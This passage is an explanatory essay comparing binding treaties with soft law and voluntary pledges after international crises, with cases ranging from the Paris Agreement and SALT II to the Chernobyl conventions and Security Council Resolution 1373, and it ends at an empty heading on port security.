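# Voluntary pledges and soft law in place of treaties after international crises

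## Treaties, soft law and voluntary pledges

After a disaster or a security shock, governments that want to respond together can sign a treaty, which binds them under international law, or adopt a non-binding text such as a declaration, a code of conduct or a joint statement with companies. Many crises end in a non-binding text; the White House accord on AI of September 2026 is a recent example. Writers on international law have argued both that such pledges bring binding law closer and that they postpone it, sometimes in the same article. Weighing these arguments requires some knowledge of how the instruments differ.

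### The instruments

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible for the breach, and the states it injures can demand reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures such as withdrawing trade concessions. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that governments have none of these legal remedies under a non-binding text. They can still complain and apply political pressure.

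Non-binding international texts are usually called soft law. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, defines it as any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles, norms, standards or other statements of expected behaviour. This includes declarations, guidelines, codes of conduct and the closing texts of summits. Shelton concedes that "law" is a misnomer for such texts but keeps the term for convenience. Some scholars instead use "soft law" for clauses in binding treaties that are too vague for a state to easily breach, which Olsson, in *Four Competing Approaches to International Soft Law*, labels "treaty soft law". Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, regard this as the minority usage. A vague treaty clause is already law, while even a clear declaration is not, so using the same term for both obscures the question of whether a declaration has hardened,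 meaning that its content has become legally binding.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise, by a state or a company, that creates no legal duty in itself. A joint call is a non-binding text that governments and companies support together, often with civil society groups involved. Companies and civil society groups have only a small role in treaties, since only states and international organisations conclude them and, as Shelton notes, treaties rarely impose direct obligations on anyone other than states.

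### How to tell whether a text binds

Whether a text is binding depends on what the participating states intended, and much less on its title. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are only stating aspirations, as they did with the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and in 2002 the International Court of Justice held that Nigeria was bound by a declaration tracing a boundary with Cameroon. Mathias Forteau, who is leading a study of non-binding agreements for the UN's International Law Commission, wrote in 2025 that a single international obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty.

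The Commission's drafting committee worked out provisional wording in May 2026, and its chair explained it in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). A clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the intention, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence case by case, including the circumstances in which states adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards.

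Drafters who want a text to be non-binding avoid the vocabulary of treaties. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a presentation by a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry (Hill, 2024), pairs "shall" in treaties with "will" in non-binding texts, "parties" with "participants", and "obligations" with "commitments". A government that announces "commitments" has therefore not necessarily accepted a legal duty.

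Even inside a treaty, a single verb can decide whether a clause obliges anyone. Two neighbouring clauses of the *Paris Agreement* (2015), the current climate treaty, make the contrast:

- Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" in cutting emissions (Article 4.4).
- "Support shall be provided to developing country Parties" (Article 4.5).

Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, reads "should" as a recommendation and "shall" as an obligation. The clause on support uses "shall" but does not name anyone who must provide it, so it appears to oblige the regime as a whole rather than any particular country. The clause on taking the lead uses "should". The text that delegates received on the last afternoon in Paris had "shall" there, and US Secretary of State John Kerry insisted on the change. *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015), a post on the law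 blog Balkinization, explains that "should" made the clause a non-binding goal, so the president alone could commit the United States to it. "Shall" creates an obligation only in a text that states intend to be binding. Bodansky notes that a "shall" in the Copenhagen Accord, the political agreement on climate that preceded Paris in 2009, creates no legal obligation.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

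Abbott and colleagues use three scales instead of a single ranking with treaties as strong and declarations as weak. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies what they must do. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary without the others, as a selection from their ratings shows.

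| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the action plan of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security and cooperation (1975) | Low | High | Low |

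A government could have found Agenda 21 more demanding than the ozone convention, even though only the convention is a treaty. Most of the convention's substantive commitments are general exhortations, and no institution with independent authority backed them. Agenda 21 is not binding, but it contains detailed norms on many subjects, and a UN commission supervised how states carried them out. The ratings are rough, since they allow only high and low with an occasional "moderate"; the Helsinki text, for example, is rated only "moderately precise" elsewhere in the same article.

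Precision is also different from strictness. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from traffic: drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Whether a rule is legally binding is also a separate question from whether it is enforced. Bodansky observes that many treaties, perhaps most, have no court to apply them and little machinery to enforce them. A US law, the Pelly Amendment, provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have broken any law.

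A declaration can be precise, monitored and even backed by sanctions without being legally binding. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal obligation makes a substantial difference to behaviour when no court or agency upholds it. They note that states word their agreements carefully, which suggests that governments believe it does.

### From signature to force

A treaty usually passes through several stages before it binds anyone, and news reports often present an early stage as the last. Negotiators first adopt a text, which states then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to the treaty, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the act by which the state consents to be bound. The time between signature and ratification allows governments to win approval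 at home, often through a vote in parliament, and to pass any legislation the treaty requires. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, typically a minimum number of ratifications, and then only for the states that have consented.

A treaty can take months or years to enter into force after it is adopted. The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, needed 55 states accounting for 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions to join, and it was in force within eleven months. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took more than ten years.

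Non-binding texts do not have to go through any of these steps. In the United Kingdom, the government does not have to notify Parliament of them, and members have no established way to debate them, according to UK Parliament's guide to procedure.

Some treaties are signed but never ratified. President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms, in 1979, but stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration then told Moscow that it would not pursue ratification either, but Reagan announced that the United States would abide by the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer report that both sides applied the rules voluntarily for several years, and are unsure whether to call this soft law or a purely political commitment.

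### Stepping stone or pressure relief

On the stepping-stone reading, a pledge is an early stage of law. Governments find out where they agree while negotiating a non-binding text, and later drafters can reuse its wording. Shelton observes that non-binding declarations preceded nearly all recent global human rights conventions. Abbott and colleagues add that a soft commitment can weaken a state's objections to later developments. If this reading is right, proposals for binding rules should gain support in the years after a pledge, some signatories should push for them, and the eventual treaty or statute should contain recognisable parts of the pledge's text.

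On the pressure-relief reading, a crisis creates public demand for action, a pledge satisfies enough of it with little effort, and attention moves on before anyone has agreed on a binding rule. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, acknowledges that soft law lets states avoid legal obligations on important subjects. Shelton lists both substituting for legal obligation and preparing for treaties among the functions of soft law. If this reading is right, a binding proposal that was under consideration before the pledge should stall or shrink after it, with opponents citing the pledge as a reason to wait. Law would then come late, perhaps only after another shock. Preemption means that a voluntary measure forestalls a stricter binding rule in this way.

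A third possibility is that a pledge changes what states and companies do without affecting later law. The SALT II limits worked roughly this way for a time, and Shelton judges that non-binding commitments have sometimes been as effective as law. In such a case, states and companies should act more in line with the pledge, while any binding proposals fare as they would have without it. Good compliance with a pledge is therefore not, on its own, evidence that binding law will follow.

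A single case can fit more than one of these accounts. Guruparan discusses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011 that covers, among other things, how companies should check for and address human rights abuses connected to their business. France made some of this checking compulsory in 2017 and Germany followed in 2021, so the principles look like a stepping stone to binding law. But Guruparan attributes such laws partly to many companies' slow response to the principles, which means the voluntary standard's shortcomings also helped to produce law. Internationally, negotiators had held six rounds of talks on a treaty by 2021, but some states still preferred soft law.

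### Three questions for each case

To compare crises as different as a nuclear accident and a factory collapse, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Was a binding proposal on the table when governments or companies made the pledge?
2. What happened to that proposal afterwards?
3. Did the content of the pledge later enter binding law?

If no one had proposed a binding agreement, the pledge did not displace one, although it may have discouraged someone from drafting one. If a proposal was made and then dropped, evidence of who dropped it and why is needed before attributing the failure to the pledge. The pledge and any later treaty also have to be compared clause by clause, because a treaty can cover the same subject and still leave the pledge's central promise voluntary.

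The Copenhagen Accord illustrates the last point. Many people had hoped for a new climate treaty in 2009, although the negotiating mandate did not specify a legal form, and they were bitterly disappointed with a political agreement. The European Union and the small island states in particular kept pressing for a treaty, new talks opened in 2011, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015. This sequence supports the stepping-stone reading. But like Copenhagen, Paris lets each country set its own contribution, and Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, stresses that the parties have no obligation to achieve these contributions. Their binding duties are to prepare them, account for them and pursue domestic measures towards them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set legally binding emission limits for developed countries. Paris was therefore a legal advance on Copenhagen but, on the targets themselves,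 a retreat from Kyoto. However, the countries with Kyoto targets produced only about a quarter of global emissions when the protocol came into force, whereas participation in Paris was close to universal.

### The missing counterfactual

The most important question is whether governments would have agreed on a treaty if no pledge had been available. Answering the earlier questions does not settle it, and nobody can observe what the Copenhagen negotiations would have produced without the accord.

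Simple comparisons cannot establish whether pledges make treaties more or less likely. Governments tend to use soft law when they disagree about norms and guard their sovereignty closely, which is also when treaties are hardest to reach. Treaties would therefore seldom follow pledges even if pledges did nothing to hinder them. The bias can also run the other way. When a treaty does follow a pledge, both may have grown out of an agreement that was already forming, in which case the pledge gets credit for a treaty it did not cause.

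It is also unclear what treaty governments would have agreed to in place of a pledge. Bodansky thinks nobody can say definitively how much the Paris Agreement's binding character matters. A binding form may make promises more credible, but it may also lead states to stay out or promise less. The fair comparison for a pledge is the treaty, if any, that governments would actually have signed and ratified, and that treaty might have required little.

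The record occasionally indicates what would have happened if negotiators had insisted on binding terms. Before the Paris talks ended, the US State Department had put in writing that it was not seeking legally binding emissions targets, and Kerry then objected to a single "shall". A binding version of that clause would probably have put American participation at risk. For most crises, the evidence is only circumstantial. It consists of whether sponsors dropped a draft soon after the pledge appeared, what reasons they gave, and how similar crises ended when no pledge was on offer. Even a minister's statement that a pledge has made a treaty unnecessary is weak evidence, since a government that never wanted the treaty may be using the statement as cover.

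## Why governments choose pledges after a shock

After a disaster or security shock, the public demands action and political leaders want a visible result within weeks or months. A treaty usually takes years to negotiate and ratify, and opponents can try to block it at every stage. A declaration can be ready by the next summit. Scholars also give reasons for choosing a pledge that would apply even if governments had plenty of time.

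### Speed and low visibility

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons why governments avoid treaties: to reach agreement quickly, to escape the political obstacles of ratification, to be able to modify or renounce the deal later, and to avoid formal and visible pledges. He points out that an informal agreement settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, while the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The two governments reached this agreement in less than two weeks. A treaty would have gone to the US Senate for debate, and the promise about Turkey could hardly have stayed secret.

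Secrecy explains less about pledges after disasters, because leaders tend to announce them on camera. But Lipson uses low visibility mainly to describe the promise itself, rather than its announcement. When a country signs a treaty, it stakes its reputation on its word in a form that every other government recognises, which makes breaking the promise more politically damaging. A communiqué can dominate the news for a day, but its promises are still "less visible and more equivocal" than a treaty's.

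Lipson also describes two drawbacks of informal agreements. They are easier to abandon, and a government that skips the ratification debate never has to assemble the officials, legislators and interest groups who would sustain the agreement while it is carried out. This is a serious loss after a shock, because those groups would have to keep the policy going once the public loses interest.

Non-binding texts are not always quick to produce, either. Cantú-Rivera (2014), in *The Expansion of International Law Beyond Treaties*, argues that they normally take less time than treaties, but his examples show that the time depends heavily on the subject. The non-binding UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples took 26 years to adopt, while the binding convention on enforced disappearances took three years to develop.

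### Ratification and the Senate

Putnam (1988) gave the classic account of how domestic politics limits international agreements. Negotiators have to agree with each other and also win approval at home. A deal is possible only if its terms can win approval in every country, and a higher threshold for approval narrows the range of acceptable terms.

The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty, so 34 senators out of 100 can always block one. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of the 66 it needed. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, notes that the convention had broad bipartisan support and attributes the Senate's reluctance partly to a fear of ceding control over American obligations to international bodies.

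Presidents can sometimes avoid the Senate by concluding an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally but relies on the president's own powers or on existing statutes. The United States joined the Paris Agreement this way. The method works best when the law already allows the government to do what it is promising. If a promise requires new legislation or new money, the president still needs Congress to approve it.

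### How long the window stays open

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fading attention could rule out a treaty. Suppose that 80% of the public supports a binding agreement immediately after a shock, that support halves every two years, and that ratification requires 50% support. Support after *t* months is then 80 × 2^(−*t*/24) per cent, which falls to 50% when *t* = 24 × log₂(80/50), or about 16 months. If the treaty took three years to draft, support would be down to 28% by the time legislators received it.

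The result depends heavily on the rate of decay and on the threshold:

| Support halves every | Window if ratification needs 50% | Window if it needs two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | Under 2 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 3 months |
| 2 years | 16 months | 6 months |
| 4 years | 33 months | 13 months |

Doubling the halving time doubles the window. Raising the threshold from half to two-thirds shortens it by about 60%, whatever the rate of decay.

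A weakness of the model is that support probably returns to roughly where it was before the shock instead of decaying towards zero. If 40% of the public already wanted a treaty, and only the additional 40 points halve every two years, the majority lasts for four years instead of 16 months. If more than half wanted one before the shock, the majority never disappears, and the absence of a treaty needs a different explanation. Public support is also only a rough guide to how legislators will vote.

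There is little evidence on how fast support actually fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarm fades as people realise what a solution would cost, but he did not estimate a rate. According to Gallup, 43% of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales in October 2011, and 58% did in December 2012, just after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. By October 2013 the figure was 49%. Total support had fallen by only a sixth, but at that pace the increase would halve in about seven months. These polls cover one unusually polarised domestic issue in one country, so they are weak evidence about support for treaties. With a seven-month halving time and the same 40% starting level, the majority in the illustration would last 14 months.

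That would be too short for most treaty negotiations, though governments have occasionally concluded binding agreements within months of a disaster.

### States that the others cannot do without

One country's ratification problem can determine the form of the agreement for everyone. In Paris, the United States was the state at risk of dropping out, and a climate treaty without one of the largest emitters achieves much less. Governments in this position choose between a binding text that leaves out an important state and a non-binding text that includes every state they need. The difficulty grows with the number of indispensable states. If ten of them each had a 90% chance of ratifying, independently of one another, the chance of all ten ratifying would be only about 35%.

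Negotiating procedures can give a veto even to states that matter less. Meyer writes that willing states could conclude a traditional treaty without a holdout, but that much negotiation now takes place in standing bodies, such as the regular conferences of a treaty's members. Many of these bodies decide by consensus, so a government can weaken a text it does not intend to ratify. Meyer believes this happened in Kampala in 2010, when members of the International Criminal Court negotiated amendments on the crime of aggression. States that favoured weaker amendments won concessions, although some probably never planned to accept the result.

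Meyer argues that governments accept consensus rules because these guarantee every member a place in later negotiations, which makes states more willing to concede something now in return for a later concession on another subject. Consensus sometimes leads to paralysis, and he sees soft law as a "safety valve" for it. A government that would block a binding rule may let a recommendation pass, because ignoring a recommendation has milder consequences than breaking a rule. Some bodies can also adopt non-binding decisions without the consensus they need for binding ones.

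### Sovereignty, uncertainty and the cost of bargaining

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in a 2000 article that soft law is "often preferable on its own terms" and not merely what remains when a treaty fails. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) quotes this conclusion and sets out the reasoning. Binding law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, and it can provide courts or committees to interpret the rules and monitor compliance. It is most useful where the gains from cooperation are large and governments have strong incentives to cheat. But it also has drawbacks, and three of them tend to be serious after a shock.

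Sovereignty costs arise because a binding rule limits what a government can do and may give an outside body a say in its decisions. They are highest in politically sensitive areas such as national security.

Governments often have to respond to a crisis before investigators have established what went wrong. A binding rule adopted at that point could lock in the wrong remedy, since treaties are slow to amend. A pledge gives governments time to learn. This reason for choosing a pledge should therefore weaken as the facts become known.

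Treaties are more difficult to negotiate than pledges because negotiators fight harder over words that will bind them. Abbott and Snidal expect this difficulty to grow with the number of parties, doubt about the facts, problems with ratification and unequal effects on the countries involved. A pledge lowers the stakes of each clause, so governments with different interests can settle sooner.

### The cost of breaking a promise

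Guzman and Meyer begin by comparing governments with companies. Companies often sign a non-binding letter of intent before a contract. But governments routinely leave important final agreements unenforceable, which large, sophisticated firms rarely do.

Governments choose pledges partly because the penalties for breaking a treaty usually don't compensate the injured state. When a court orders a company to pay damages, the injured party gains what the company loses. By contrast, a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which its partner does not gain, and if the partner retaliates, both sides lose. Making an agreement binding therefore deters some breaches but increases the parties' combined losses from each one that still occurs. Guzman and Meyer argue that states will choose soft law when these expected additional losses outweigh the benefit of deterring breaches.

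Suppose a breach causes the two parties a joint loss of 10 units, and penalties add 5 units if the agreement is non-binding and 25 if it is binding. If the chance of a breach is 30% under a pledge and 20% under a treaty, the expected joint loss is 4.5 units for the pledge (0.3 × 15) and 7 for the treaty (0.2 × 35), so the pledge is better for both. If the treaty reduced the chance of a breach to 5%, its expected loss would be only 1.75 units, and the parties should prefer it. On this argument, pledges are better where making the agreement binding would do little to prevent breaches.

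Guzman and Meyer's other main argument is that soft law suits governments that expect their rules may need revision and are content for one state, or a small group, to lead the change. Some states break a rule to take advantage of partners who still keep it, while others break it openly because they think it is outdated and want everyone to change course. Both kinds of breach have milder consequences under soft law. The risk is that a state with purely selfish motives can present its breach as an attempt to update the rule.

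Guzman and Meyer assume that governments want to maximise the joint value of their agreements. That is a strong assumption after a shock, when leaders may care more about announcing an agreement than about what it achieves in ten years' time.

### Promises that are easy to keep

Governments can also reduce the risk of a breach by promising very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept other scholars' finding that states mostly comply with treaties even without enforcement. They think states comply because they tend to choose treaties they can easily keep. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Good compliance with a shallow agreement is little evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

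A model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% illustrates why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain even more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country temporarily suspends the agreement. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the suspension has to last longer to deter it. A 5% cut needs a suspension of two periods. With the values chosen for the model, even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

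The model concerns treaties, but its logic applies more strongly to pledges, because breaking a pledge usually brings a weaker penalty. If Downs and colleagues are right, the pledges that states keep should mostly be shallow. The defenders of soft law whom Shaffer and Pollack survey argue instead that non-binding texts allow deeper cooperation, because governments promise more when they do not have to worry about enforcement. The two views are partly compatible, since a pledge can be ambitious on paper and change little in practice. Choosing between them requires comparing what signatories did with what they would have done without the pledge, and a record of compliance does not provide that comparison.

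### Fewer new treaties

There is evidence that treaties have become rarer, as we would expect if these pressures have grown. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, conclude from a two-year project with more than 40 scholars and 30 case studies that formal international law is stagnating in quantity and quality. They say informal lawmaking is increasingly taking its place in fields including finance, health, the environment and internet regulation. In an earlier version, *The stagnation of international law* (2012), they date the rise of these alternatives to the 2000s and link it to a more diverse and networked society.

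In 2014, the *American Journal of International Law* hosted an online exchange titled "The End of Treaties?". Meyer argues that the traditional treaty is in decline. He cites the Copenhagen and Cancún climate accords, the Basel III rules on bank capital that followed the financial crisis, and the failure of the World Trade Organization's members to reach a major agreement in the twenty years since its founding. Cantú-Rivera disagrees, arguing that when a few states withdraw from a treaty or refuse to ratify it, most of the others usually stay, and that developing countries had been concluding more investment agreements with each other. Israel (2014), in *Treaty Stasis*, adds that a shift from multilateral treaties to bilateral and non-binding arrangements may be a sign of success, because states have less need to write a general framework of law once one exists and works.

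The usual measure of multilateral treaty-making is the number of new treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, uses this count and agrees that new deposits have slowed since the early 2000s. That does not necessarily mean fewer new binding rules, because the count leaves out amendments and protocols to existing treaties. For example, it omits the Kigali Amendment of 2016, through which the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases.

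Kravik also found that states still regularly try to negotiate treaties. He sees some signs that the field is saturated, as Israel's argument would suggest, but thinks the main constraint is that the traditional great powers cannot negotiate new binding rules as the relative influence of the United States and its allies declines. He made an exception for the law of the sea, and two years later states adopted a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. A UN convention against cybercrime followed in 2024 and a World Health Organization agreement on pandemics in 2025. Three global treaties in three years make it difficult to argue that states can no longer agree on treaties, though they do not show that the slowdown is over.

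The slowdown is also weak evidence about crises in particular. The counts combine treaties that followed a shock with the much larger number that did not, and they omit proposals that governments dropped in favour of a pledge.

### Obstacles or unwillingness

Most of these explanations treat a pledge as a sensible response to some obstacle or drawback. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, observes that research on informal international organisations also tends to explain them by the benefits that formal ones lack. A less charitable explanation is that leaders choose pledges because they do not want to be constrained, and would do so even if a treaty were easy to ratify. Lipson's list is consistent with this, since a wish to avoid formal and visible pledges may have nothing to do with parliaments or deadlines.

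We cannot tell from the pledge itself which explanation is right. Verdier points out in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that governments normally signal that they are serious by accepting a burden in advance, such as a difficult ratification, or by making a commitment that would be damaging to break. Informal agreements are popular because they require neither, but this also means that a government that doesn't intend to cooperate can sign as easily as a sincere one.

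Cases in which leaders faced no obstacle, or could try to overcome one, are more informative. The Obama administration signed the disabilities convention in 2009 and asked the Senate to approve it but lost the vote, so the obstacle was real. Reagan, by contrast, kept to SALT II's limits but never asked the Senate to approve the treaty, although his own party held the majority. He told reporters in May 1982 that it "simply legitimizes an arms race." It is unknown whether the treaty could have won two-thirds of the Senate, but Reagan did not want it as law.

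The content of a pledge also helps show why a government chose it. A leader who wants a binding rule but lacks the votes in the legislature can still accept precise targets, deadlines, published reports and outside inspection, often without the legislature's approval. If a government refuses these as well, a lack of votes does not explain the refusal well. Uncertainty about the facts could justify a vague text at first, but the text should become more precise as investigators report. A pledge that is just as vague five years later suggests that the government is unwilling to commit.

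Comparing countries gives only limited evidence on whether ratification is the main obstacle to treaties. If it were, British governments should favour treaties more often than American ones do, because in Britain a treaty does not need a positive vote in Parliament. But a British government may accept a pledge simply to keep the United States in the agreement. Agreements that the United States was never going to join would be a better test.

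Drafting records and private correspondence are the most direct evidence of a government's motives, but even they can be ambiguous. The State Department's written position on the Paris targets could have come from an administration that wanted binding targets but expected the Senate to reject them, or from one that did not want binding targets. The motives also reinforce each other. A leader who dislikes a constraint has little reason to spend months gathering votes for it, and the lack of votes then looks like an obstacle.

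## Crises that did produce binding law

Researchers cannot establish why some crises ended in pledges by studying only those crises. For example, if governments negotiated by consensus in eight of ten crises that ended in pledges, but also in eight of ten that ended in a treaty, consensus cannot explain the difference in outcome. The same problem applies to explanations based on fading attention or doubts about the facts, since both accompany most crises whatever the outcome.

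This section compares four cases of binding law: the nuclear conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident, a UN Security Council resolution on terrorism and a port security code that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. The Security Council adopted its resolution 17 days after the attacks, while the Pandemic Agreement took more than five years and a treaty on reactor safety came eight years after Chernobyl. Much of the difference seems to come from what was already in place when each crisis began.

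### Chernobyl and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, asked for two draft treaties. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states began work in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by consensus on 15 August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September.

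The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states, and its drafters let states consent by signature alone, without the usual wait for ratification. It entered into force on 27 October 1986. That autumn, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN General Assembly that some 60 states had already signed it and the companion *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The second convention entered into force in February 1987.

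The experts could finish in four weeks partly because the IAEA had already published non-binding guidelines on both subjects, which the board told the drafters to take into account. Asculai and Collins trace the guidelines to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The need for them was known by 1982, when 44 of 56 countries said in an IAEA survey that they might need outside help in a major radiation accident, according to the US government's audit office, GAO (1985).

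Two sets of non-binding IAEA guidelines became the models for the binding conventions: *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) for the assistance convention, and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) for the notification convention.

| Subject | Non-binding guidelines | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents count | A release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same test, in the same words |
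| Warning other states | Neighbours' authorities "should be notified forthwith" | The state "shall forthwith notify" affected states and the IAEA |
| Who takes part | Neighbouring states that choose to make an arrangement | Every party, whether or not it is a neighbour |
| Giving help | No state has to offer or provide it | A state that receives a request must promptly decide and reply |
| Unresolved disputes | Arbitration if any party requests it | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both |

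On notification, the convention kept the guidelines' threshold and most of their list of information to share, but made them binding by changing "should" to "shall". It also extended the duty to notify well beyond neighbouring states. On assistance, the legal form changed more than the substance. A party can lawfully refuse to help as long as it replies promptly, and it can opt out of the clauses that protect foreign helpers from lawsuits and taxes. One passage in the treaty, on who should command a foreign team, keeps the guidelines' "should".

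The drafters' hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons, and the binding treaty was possible only because a voluntary pledge covered them. Iran proposed covering accidents with weapons and weapons tests. Until the day before the meeting closed, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The drafters compromised on a separate article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. The American expert said his government would voluntarily report any accident with possible effects across borders, and the British and Chinese experts promised notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons.

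Before 1986, few countries had made formal arrangements to share information and help each other in emergencies, despite the IAEA's guidelines. Three IAEA officials, Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, asked why in *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, an article published in autumn 1986. The Nordic countries had signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, but no other members had followed. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and some European neighbours signed bilateral deals in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Governments elsewhere tended not to act on the guidance because they were reassured that it existed and confident that they would never need it. Soviet experts had even attended the 1984 meeting that drafted the notification guidelines.

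The guidelines were only a limited step toward a treaty. They supplied the wording for one but apparently created little demand for it, and the comfort of having them may have been a reason to do nothing more. Governments made them binding only after a second, far worse accident.

### Eight more years for reactor safety

Both conventions apply once something has gone wrong, and neither sets any standard for how to build or run a reactor. A country that expects no accident therefore gives up little by joining. A rule on reactor design could force a government to rebuild or close plants, and to let foreigners judge its regulators.

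Governments agreed on a nuclear safety treaty only in June 1994. Western concern about ageing Soviet-designed reactors had grown after communism collapsed, and the IAEA's members backed a proposal for a safety convention in 1991. According to the US administration's explanation to Congress, experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994, before a final conference of more than 80 countries. The treaty entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

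Even then, governments accepted few specific obligations. The preamble to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) calls it an "incentive Convention", commits parties to fundamental safety principles and leaves responsibility for safety to each state. As the Carnegie Endowment (2015) explains, parties are legally bound to maintain a high level of safety but not to meet the IAEA's technical standards, which remain voluntary. Every three years, each party reports on its own plants and the others criticise the report. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the convention has no verification provisions and covers only civilian power plants. Peer criticism may still embarrass a government into making improvements, but it is much weaker than inspection.

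The next nuclear disaster, at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, led only to a pledge, even though a treaty and an institution were already in place. Switzerland proposed amending the treaty to require new plants to meet stricter design goals and older ones to move towards them. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

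### Resolution 1373: binding every state in 17 days

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001. It obliged every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and deny them safe haven. No state had to sign or ratify anything, because all of them had accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. The procedure under the UN Charter works as follows:

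1. The Council determines that there is a threat to international peace (Article 39). It had already described the attacks this way on 12 September.
2. It invokes Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting financial links (Article 41).
3. At least nine of its 15 members vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. The vote on Resolution 1373 was unanimous.
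4. All UN members must then carry out the decision (Article 25), even if it conflicts with another treaty (Article 103).

Only some of the resolution's paragraphs are binding, and the verb marks the difference, as with "shall" and "should". The Council "decides" that states shall criminalise terrorist financing and freeze assets, but only "calls upon" them to exchange information and join the existing treaties on terrorism.

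The Council also had a text to borrow from, a convention against terrorist financing that the UN General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect, but only four states had ratified it in the 21 months before the attacks. Resolution 1373 copied the core of the convention's definition of the crime almost word for word and made it binding on 189 countries at once.

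To comply, many governments had to pass new criminal laws and give officials new powers over bank accounts, and every government had to report its progress to a Council committee within 90 days. The Council did not define terrorism, so each government could decide whom to call a terrorist, and critics warned that some would use the resolution against political opponents. Legal scholars also objected that 15 states had legislated for all the others. The Council had previously used its binding powers mostly against particular countries or groups, but this resolution set general rules with no end date.

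The UN Security Council again imposed binding rules on all states in 2004, with a resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands, but such cases are rare. The procedure is quick only when all five permanent members want the measure or are willing to let it pass. It cannot bind a permanent member to a rule that member opposes.

### Port security and tacit acceptance

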